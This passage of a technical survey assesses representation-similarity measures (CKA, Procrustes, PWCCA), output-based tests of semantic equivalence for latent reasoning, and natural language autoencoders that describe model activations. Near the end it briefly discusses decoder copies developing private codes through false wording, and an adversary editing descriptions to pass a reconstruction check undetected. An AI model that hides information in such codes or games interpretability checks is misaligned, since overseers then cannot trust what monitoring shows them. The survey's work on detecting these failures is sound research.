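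The first test was to delete principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. A change counted as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained with different random seeds. The change in CKA didn't reach that threshold until 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. CKA was insensitive to this loss because it depends mostly on the largest directions of variation.

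Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other and measures the remaining mismatch, reached its threshold at 85%. A third measure, PWCCA, reached its threshold at 55% but was too sensitive to random seeds. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in seed was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

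Ding and colleagues then made the test quantitative. From a set of representations, they took the one with the best task score as the reference $A$. For every other representation $B$, they computed the distance $d(A,B)$ and the difference in score $|f(A)-f(B)|$, and correlated the two rankings:

| What varied | Task | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
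| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that share words but don't entail each other | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The weak results for antonyms and numbers are worrying for safety uses, because many reversals swap a word for its antonym or change a number. But the models' scores may have varied less on these tasks, which would make any correlation harder to find.

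*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Even for language models, its usefulness depended on which property was being compared. In one set of BERT models, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in output probabilities but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. The benchmark uses classifiers' final hidden layers, so it provides little evidence about the middle layers that many safety methods alter.

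A similarity score also has to be compared with the score that unrelated representations would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions $d$ relative to the number of texts $n$. In the simplest case, where all coordinates vary equally and independently, this baseline is about $d/(d+n)$. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 texts, two unrelated sets of representations would score about 0.80. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their baseline should be lower, but an evaluator has to measure it.

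To test whether a similarity score between two models could be due to chance, the evaluator shuffles one model's vectors among the texts, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. If none of 199 shuffles reaches the observed score, the p-value is 1/200. An evaluator who reports only the best-matching pair of layers must also take the best pair in every shuffle, because two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

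After this correction, most of the evidence that larger models converge on the same overall geometry disappeared. An input's neighbours were still similar across models, but its distances to them were not. This is another reason not to transfer a radius from one model to another. However, the shuffling test only shows whether two representations are related at all. An unlearned model starts as a copy of the original, so it will usually pass this test, and the evaluator still needs a retrained reference.

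Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that has one. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves that two tasks can have identical representations but push the output layer's weights in unrelated directions during training. In one experiment, the tasks used identical prompts and differed only in the correct answer word. When used to choose which task to train on first, a measure based on activations picked the best one 20% of the time, no better than chance, while one that included prediction errors did so 66.7% of the time. Showing that activations are similar therefore can't replace a relearning test.

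*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) compared Qwen3 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions in different languages. Languages in which the models gave more similar answers also had closer sentence representations, after subtracting the similarity of unrelated sentences. This supports a link between distance and behaviour across languages, but it doesn't give a radius for individual sentences.

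### Defining sameness through outputs

*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) defines sameness of meaning without using distance. The paper studies latent reasoning, in which a model carries vectors from step to step instead of writing out its reasoning. Two outputs are equivalent if they express the same content. For example, two differently worded explanations of why 13 is prime are equivalent, but neither is equivalent to a claim that 3 divides 13.

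Let $T_c$ be the vector that represents a context $c$, and let $\mu_c$ be the distribution of outputs that follow from it. If the output is already complete, $\mu_c$ is a distribution over meanings instead. A valid set of representations must satisfy

$$T_{c_1}=T_{c_2}\iff \mu_{c_1}=\mu_{c_2}$$

for contexts at the same stage. Replacing the written reasoning with its vector must also leave later predictions unchanged. Read from left to right, the formula is separation with a radius of zero, and from right to left it is coverage with a radius of zero. Ordinary activations can't meet the coverage half exactly, because different texts almost surely have different states, so a practical test still needs a radius.

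Seddik and Fard prove that, for a finite set of inputs, validity is equivalent to the strongest form of four properties:

- Causality: the vector can replace the written reasoning without changing later predictions.
- Minimality: the vector keeps only the information about the input that the output needs.
- Separability: some projection distinguishes the vectors of contexts whose outputs differ in meaning.
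- Stability: equivalent outputs have the same vector, and the vector shows how the model's possible answers are spread over different meanings.

To measure causality, they compare the KL divergence in later predictions when the vector replaces the reasoning with the divergence when nothing does:

$$R(T)=1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(T)}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

The score is 1 if the vector works as well as the text and 0 if it works no better than leaving the reasoning out. The controls are a random vector and the vector from another question.

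An audit tested six methods for four properties. The three methods that need no training failed on all four across five models and 23 reasoning tasks. The little reasoning they recovered wasn't specific to the question, since another question's vector did about as well. Among the three trained methods, tested on school mathematics, CODI and SIM-CoT satisfied every property except minimality, while CoLaR satisfied only separability and stability. Wrong answers were more common where scores on the properties were low.

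The causality results are the most convincing because they come from the model's own predictions. For separability and stability, Seddik and Fard used cosine similarity between sentence embeddings to decide which outputs were alike, so an answer and its reversal could count as the same. They also did not measure whether differently worded outputs have the same vector, so they did not test that part of coverage.

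### Alternatives to raw distance

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between outputs | Whether next-token predictions match | Equivalent wording, and changes that appear later or in other contexts |
| Entailment between generated answers | Whether each answer follows from the other | Answers that weren't sampled, and the judge's errors |
| Semantic entropy | How widely answers spread over different meanings | Which meanings the answers have |
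| Decoding an activation into words | What a second model writes about the activation | Facts the decoder omits or invents |

If altering an activation changes a model's reply from "Yes" to "Correct", the KL divergence may be large even though the meaning is the same. A judge that checks whether each reply entails the other should classify the two as equivalent. But the judge is usually another model, so it needs to pass the same test with paraphrases and reversals.

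Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with several sampled answers. The evaluator groups them by meaning and computes

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose six of eight answers recommend withholding a drug and two recommend giving it. After someone alters an activation, two recommend withholding it and six recommend giving it. The entropy is 0.56 nats both times, although the usual recommendation has reversed. Comparing the groups' shares directly would reveal the change. The grouping also needs a test of its own. Seddik and Fard grouped answers with a cosine threshold, which makes the result depend on distance again.

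### Does reconstruction error bring the assumption back?

Decoding an activation into words seems to avoid distances altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation $h$ in English and another to turn the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Both learn to make $\hat h$ close to $h$. For vectors of length 1,

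$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2=2\,(1-\cos(h,\hat h))$$

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the training reward in this form, so the check on a description is a cosine distance. Trusting a description because its reconstruction is accurate assumes separation for descriptions, meaning that a false description would produce a more distant vector.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this assumption on a decoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing one claim at a time in a description with a false one. The replacement noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a description left its score largely intact. Reconstructions were therefore close together for descriptions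 with the same meaning, but also for many with different meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their training objective doesn't require a description to relate to the activation's meaning. Their decoders often invented details, such as a historical source that the text never mentioned, though the general themes were more reliable. Deleting true claims from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

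The evidence for private codes, in which the two copies rely on false wording to exchange information, is more mixed. These codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard runs on toy models whose contents were known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in decoders for Claude models, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French did little harm to reconstruction.

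In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. In one of Anthropic's experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description produced a steering vector that changed Claude's choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that it could represent the instructions instead of a belief about the reward.

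Better reconstruction doesn't always make a decoder more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained decoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations. All their evaluation scores improved during the first 100, but then the decoders got worse at revealing mathematical techniques and the historical period of a text, while reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate but less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague.

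A decoder's answers should also be compared with those of a model given only the text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions without giving it any activations. It answered 64% correctly. One earlier decoder also scored 64%, and another scored 38%. When a decoder had stored facts that the model under study lacked, its answers often drew on those facts.

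Bazzani and Mossing's decoders did better on a similar comparison. Qwen3-8B judged writers' ages, their native languages and the periods of books more accurately from the descriptions than from the texts, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a stronger reader wouldn't have needed the activations.

Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations, then checking descriptions against the probe. In one test on Pythia-160M, an adversary edited descriptions to improve their reconstruction score while making false claims. The probe still distinguished false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without the training. The method covers only facts the developer chose in advance, and the evidence so far comes from small models.
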